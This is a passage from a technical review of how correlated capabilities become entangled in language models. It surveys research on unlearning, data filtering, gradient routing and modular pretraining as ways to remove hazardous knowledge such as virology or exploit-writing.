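Damage is also partly predictable from the text alone. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten groups of topics and removed each from two language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, training directly against the forget set increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It rose by these average factors:

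| Text tested after unlearning | Rise in perplexity | Fall in multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.2-fold | 9.3 points |
| Other passages in the same topic group | 3.8-fold | 3.6 points |
| Passages in other groups | 2.4-fold | 2.9 points |

The accuracy figures come from a smaller test of the same model and method. Su and colleagues also trained a predictor that compared the forget set with other passages before unlearning. For this model and method, it explained 82% of the variance in relative damage on topic groups it had not been trained on. The most useful features included how similar the forget set and the other passages were in meaning and wording. Passages can be similar even if no document combines their subjects, so this study does not measure correlation or range.

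### How often two things occur together

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training text of OLMo-7B. They compared common and rare facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. The common facts were harder to unlearn.

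The same happened in small models trained on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. In one of these models, unlearning reduced question-answering accuracy below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies, but the model still completed the frequent ones about 20 percentage points more accurately than the rare ones.

Such counts cover only the "both" cell. The first two invented corpora each have 900 documents in that cell, so the count cannot distinguish them, although the theory predicts separate units for one and mixed units for the other. Calculating a correlation requires all four cells. The study measured how completely a fact disappeared but did not relate the counts to the damage elsewhere.

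A fact can also be connected to many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of characters in the Harry Potter books and of US senators, linking names that occurred together. They scored each prompt higher if it mentioned more names close to the central ones. Before unlearning, models recalled better-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Afterwards, the sign depended on the method:

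| Unlearning method | Correlation between connectedness and recall |
|---|---|
| Train the model to give generic answers | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Train against the facts while limiting changes elsewhere | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Co-occurrence strength therefore predicts what survives only if you also know the method. Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to name more or fewer connected people and report that recall moved in the directions these correlations predict, but the extra names could also act as hints. Before the rewriting, recall under the second method was higher for well-connected prompts than for poorly connected ones (0.37 against 0.13), which does not fit the negative correlation. The score measures the strength of co-occurrence, not which combinations are missing.

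### Co-occurrence and the geometry of activity

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a linear map from subject to object, such as from France to Paris, fits a model's activity better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together. This linearity concerns relations between concepts, so it does not show that units are linear in the sources.

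*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives shapes in model representations, such as the circle formed by the months, from the co-occurrence of every pair of words. These shapes persist under even large disturbances to the co-occurrence statistics because many words together determine them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) connects this account to transformers, finding that a model's average attention between tokens correlates strongly with their co-occurrence.

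This is a problem for predictions from a single table of two capabilities. If B never occurs without A, a model might still separate them if many capabilities similar to B do occur without A. These studies concern pairwise frequencies, not range, and none of them tests whether removing one cell of the table makes two capabilities share units.

Co-occurrence also explains less as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models learn to connect words with descriptions of a scene. Early gains tracked how often the word and the description occurred together within the same 512 tokens, but later gains did not. Document counts may therefore predict entanglement better in a partly trained model than in a finished one.

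### Neurons for languages, subjects and code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, come closest to testing whether the make-up of the training data determines which capabilities have their own neurons. They examined 939,008 feedforward neurons in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity across four kinds of text and called the neuron selective if one kind accounted for more than 60% of the total.

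Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons were selective among English, Spanish, Chinese and code. When the researchers switched off the 2% of neurons most specific to one of these, the model got much worse at it, but its performance on the others hardly changed. No neuron was selective among four broad academic subjects, although a linear classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity with more than 85% accuracy.

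Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training data consists of separate kinds of text. However, they assumed how much these kinds overlapped rather than measuring it, so the study establishes neither correlation nor range.

The language result fits the third invented corpus, since most documents are in one language. But most documents also concern one subject, so the theory would predict separate units for subjects too. The results may differ because a subject consists of many smaller features, several of which it shares with other subjects. The averages may also hide a neuron that responds strongly to a few biological terms and weakly to everything else. Saha and colleagues found in other networks that functions that share units can still occupy separate directions.

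*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did find neurons specialised for broad domains in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using tasks in language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning. Intervening on the top 0.1% of neurons for a task's own domain reduced accuracy by 18% to 26%, compared with 2% to 4% for matched neurons from other domains. The study used larger models and a different method of choosing neurons, so the absence of subject neurons in the smaller models may not be general.

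Code and mathematics were entangled in the models Armstrong and colleagues studied. Switching off the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. The test had only 150 problems, but a drop this large in all three models is unlikely to be chance. An empty cell in the joint distribution is an unlikely cause, because there is plenty of code without word problems and plenty of mathematics without code. Shared skills, such as keeping track of quantities through several steps, would explain the drop better.

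### Correlation and erasing information

Even when two capabilities have separate units, correlation limits how much information you can erase. In the first corpus, after you delete the unit for B, the unit for A still correctly predicts in 9,900 of the 10,000 cases whether a document needs B.

Some methods erase a concept by removing the directions in a model's activity that correlate with it, so that no linear readout can detect it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the activity must keep its covariance with a task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that erasing the concept still conflicts with preserving task information when the concept and the task are correlated. If the remaining activity contains no information about the concept by itself but still contains information about the task, it must contain some information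 about the concept once the task variable is known.

Suppose the remaining activity depended only on whether a document needs A. In the first corpus, 95% of the documents that need B also need A, compared with 0.6% of those that do not need B, so the activity would also carry information about B. To hide B overall while still carrying information about A, the activity must also vary with B among the documents that need A, among those that do not, or both. This limit depends on correlation and applies even when all four combinations of needing A and needing B occur. It concerns hiding whether a document needs B, which is a stricter goal than leaving the model unable to do B.

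## Training so that a correlated capability can be removed

A developer who expects to remove a capability later can prepare during training by changing which combinations of capabilities the data contain, steering the learning of the unwanted capability into units set aside for it, or leaving out the documents that teach it. The second invented corpus is a hard case for all three methods. In it, 900 documents need both A and B, 50 need only A, and none needs only B.

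### Filling the empty cell

According to the linear theory, the corpus should include documents that need B without A. In principle, one such document is enough, because the unit for "A without B" then needs a bias. Extra documents that need only A do not help, because they increase the activity of the unit for "A without B" and of a separate unit for A by the same amount, so mixing saves as much as before.

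Reweighting, which counts some documents more heavily in training, can help when a cell is almost empty, but not when it is empty. In the first corpus, for example, 50 documents need only B. A ReLU network gets a lower total penalty by ignoring those 50 unless training penalises errors at least 18 times as heavily as activity. Counting each of the 50 documents ten times lowers this threshold to 1.8. The threshold depends on the ratio of documents that need both capabilities to documents that need only B, so a corpus a thousand times larger must contain a thousand times as many documents that need only B to keep the same threshold.

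Strong correlation can also favour a nonlinear unit for "both", once more than half of the documents that need one capability also need the other. Counting every document that needs only A or only B 18 times would remove this advantage too, although the correlation would still be 0.41. Bringing it to zero would take a factor of 57. According to the theory, then, the data must contain enough of the rare combinations but need not be uncorrelated. However, a network could memorise 50 documents that it sees so often, so adding new documents is safer than giving existing ones more weight.

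Some cells have to stay empty, because no document can need exploit-writing without programming.

### Image models trained on correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, measured what correlation does to disentanglement in 4,260 models, most of them trained without labels. They used variational autoencoders and image datasets with known factors. In each dataset they correlated two factors by drawing their values with a probability proportional to

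exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

where c₁ and c₂ are the two factors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small σ means a strong correlation. In one version of Shapes3D the correlated factors were the object's size and the camera's angle. The last two columns give a score that is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. The second column follows from the formula.

| σ | Frequency of a mismatched corner relative to a matching one | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
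|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was smaller in the two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

The mismatched corners empty as the correlation grows, so we cannot tell from these results whether the entanglement comes from the correlation or the emptying corners. At σ = 0.4 the factors are clearly entangled even though the mismatched corners still occur. One reason is specific to the variational autoencoder, whose training objective compares the code with a fixed distribution in which the hidden units are independent. If each unit coded one of two correlated factors, the units would be correlated too, and the code would not match that distribution. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, such a model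 can reproduce the distribution of correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled. The energy costs in the range theorem contain no such term. Adding rare combinations might therefore be enough to separate the factors under an energy cost but not in a variational autoencoder.

The researchers also tried two repairs. First, they used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled hidden units to the two factors, and replaced the units with its predictions. This lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Second, they trained new models on pairs of images that differ in a single factor. These models often separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. Information about what varies can therefore replace the missing combinations of factors.

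### A penalty on gaps in the code

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replaced the demand for independent units with a weaker one. A set of variables has *factorised support* if every combination of their individual values is possible, however unlikely. This is stricter than range independence. The method encourages the hidden units to have this property, two at a time:

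1. Encode a batch of images.
2. For two hidden units, list every combination of a value of the first with a value of the second.
3. For each combination, measure the distance to the nearest pair of values that an image in the batch actually produced.
4. Take the largest of these distances, which is the size of the worst gap.
5. Repeat for all pairs of units, add up the results, and add a multiple of the sum to the reconstruction loss.

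If three images have the codes (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the combination (1, 0) is missing and the nearest code is 1 away, so the penalty is 1. A fourth image at (0.9, 0.1) would reduce the penalty to 0.14. The network could also eliminate the penalty by giving every image the same code, but then it could not reconstruct the images.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models, some of them on correlated data, and tested disentanglement on uncorrelated data. These are median scores out of 100 on Shapes3D:

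| Correlation in the training images | β-VAE | β-VAE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The experiments with correlated pairs used σ = 0.1, at which the mismatched corners are effectively absent from the training images, so the penalty improved separation without those images. But it helped just as much when the factors were uncorrelated, so part of the gain is unrelated to correlation. Scores on the two other datasets were much lower. With one correlated pair, the penalty raised them from 9.5 to 19.7 on one and from 20.5 to 28.4 on the other.

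*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no method can put correlated factors into statistically independent subspaces, even when every factor is labeled. It proposes aiming for conditional independence instead, which resembles the correction that Dorrell and colleagues made to InfoM.

### Gradient routing

Instead of relying on the data to separate two capabilities, a developer can decide which weights learn from which text. For each training example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which tells it how to change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In code, they replace a unit's activity with

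mask × activity + (1 − mask) × copy

where the copy has the same value but counts as a constant when the algorithm computes gradients. The mask therefore never changes the network's output. When it is 0, the example cannot teach anything through that unit.

To make a capability removable, the researchers follow three steps:

1. Add new units to some of the layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. On chosen words in the text to be forgotten, reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
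3. Delete the new units and briefly train the rest on other text to repair the damage.

The experiment used a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. The text to be forgotten was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed the topic better than retraining without the labelled ones. When all of them were labelled, the model retrained without them was the most resistant to relearning the topic. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

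The side effects were larger in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. Afterward, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on the biology text and 0.03 above on web text.

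Cloud and colleagues explain the success with partial labels by *absorption*, which is different from the effect of the same name in sparse autoencoders. Once the new units have learned something useful from labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text. The error on that text is then already small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". This spread helps when labels are incomplete, but it also puts neighbouring knowledge in the part to be deleted.

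### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve a few feedforward units and attention heads in every layer and treat three groups of text differently:

| Text | Units that take part | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to forget | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other topics | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

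The last row trains the network to work without the reserved units, which the developer sets to zero after training. The mask now acts on the gradients of the weights. The earlier version masked the gradients of the units' activities, which disturbed the learning of other weights and still allowed the masked units' outgoing weights to change during training on the text to be forgotten.

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, much like the set-up of Wybitul and colleagues. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, and the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units per layer for it. They compared masking with a weak filter, which leaves out articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given loss on general topics, masking left the model worse at biology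 than either filter did. Masking also slowed learning, which was equivalent to losing about 5% or 6% of the training compute.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, as absorption predicts.

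The Wikipedia model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology:

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

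Part of this resistance may come from slower learning in general. In the later stages, the masked model relearned biology as fast as a weakly filtered model whose training had been stopped early, at the same general loss.

### Modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled routing to models with up to five billion parameters. Each feedforward layer has a large core and a small module for each removable subject. When the model trains on text about a subject, both the core and that subject's module are active. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability *p* that the developer chooses.

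This probability determines how much the subjects and the core can share. The researchers varied it in models trained on children's stories, with four removable topics. They scored each model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means equal performance.

| Model | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
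|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, *p* = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Modules, *p* = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modules, *p* = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The more a model's capabilities benefit from shared learning, the less completely one of them can be removed. The filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because a model can learn most of what it needs for one kind of story from the others.

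In an 800-million-parameter model, the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single run with modules came close to five filtered models on all the measures, with a fifth of the training compute. The removed subjects fell further behind as models grew, with both modules and filtering, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. Small adapters added to a finished core did about as well as modules when every document had a label. When half of the labels were missing, modules lowered the score on the removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The core scored slightly lower with modules, at 0.96 against 0.99.

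Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing after pretraining to models with up to 32 billion parameters. They often removed an unwanted behaviour even where their labels had missed it, but they call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, the gradients separated less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found.

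### Leaving the documents out

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data needs no change to the network, and the model never learns from the removed text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filtered models resisted retraining better than models that had unlearned the material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The classifier caught 98% of hazardous biology documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. It removed over 8% of the training data.

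When capabilities A and B are correlated, filtering out B harms A even if the classifier is perfect, and the harm depends on how much of A's training text also needs B. In the second corpus, filtering removes 900 of the 950 documents that teach A. If half of all documents needed A and 1% needed both, filtering would remove only 2% of the documents that teach A.

The Wikipedia experiment shows this drawback on a small scale. A model trained with only the biology articles left out had a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science than the unfiltered model, even though all the articles on those subjects remained in its training data.

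### When B always needs A

If routing sends everything learned from the 900 documents to removable units, the rest of the network has to learn A from the other 50, as it would after filtering. The removable units must then also learn much of A, or the model does worse at B. If the 900 documents also train the rest of the network, it learns A better but also learns some of B. The module experiment measured this trade-off for story topics. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap substantially, and Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient.

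The difficulty is smaller if B requires A but A mostly does not require B, as with writing exploits (B) and programming (A). Routing blocks gradients but not the forward computation, so units for B can use what the rest of the network has computed for A without copying it. The 900 documents could also teach A to the rest of the network if the developer routed only the words that need B, much as Cloud and colleagues routed single words. This would require labels for words instead of documents. That the documents could teach A this way is an inference, since their experiment did not test such a pair of capabilities. No method can remove A and keep B, because B requires A.

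Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let training determine where shared knowledge is stored. Their one-billion-parameter model has 500 feedforward units per layer that are active on all text and 8,000 more, of which each Wikipedia article activates a fixed, random set of 100. All active units receive unmasked gradients. Training on other articles keeps disturbing what the shared units learn about a fact found in only one article, so that article's own units learn it first. A fact found in many articles accumulates in the shared units.

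After the researchers switched off an article's units, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles also contained. On both kinds of fact, it closely matched a model retrained without the article. Standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds at about the same rate. If all the documents that need B were treated as one source, switching off that source's units should likewise preserve A only to the extent that other documents reinforce it, and the second corpus has only 50 such documents.

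The range theorem predicts mixed units for this corpus, but that does not rule out routing. The theorem describes the lowest-energy code when training can adjust every weight on every example. Routing restricts which weights each example can adjust, so the code it produces does not have to be the lowest-energy one. The extra energy may also be small. It is about 6% in the linear calculation for this corpus with λ = 0.01.

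In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, routing separated two sets of handwritten digits that a single code could have served. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 also reconstructed 5 to 9 well, so the two sets share most of their features. Cloud and colleagues then trained a network on all ten digits, routed each set to its own half of the code, and penalised the absolute values of the activities. A new decoder that received only the half for 5 to 9 could not reconstruct 0 to 4.

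Sharing can return wherever training lets both parts learn together. In the module experiment, core text sometimes activated a random module as well. When core text always activated one, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. Absorption could have a similar effect on correlated capabilities. If the removable units learn A from the 900 documents, they will also help with unlabelled documents that need only A, and the rest of the network will be under less pressure to learn A. Ward and colleagues suggest that such a loss of useful representations may explain why their method sometimes did worse than others on the intended task. Selective gradient masking counteracts this by switching off the reserved units on text labelled as safe, but here that text includes at most 50 documents that need A.

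None of these routing experiments varied how often two capabilities occur together. Most of the removed subjects had their own documents, as in the third invented corpus, where the theory predicts separate units even without routing. The closest case to the second corpus is biology and its neighbouring sciences in Wikipedia. There, the masked model's loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science was between the losses of the weakly and strictly filtered models, while its loss on biology was higher than that of either model.
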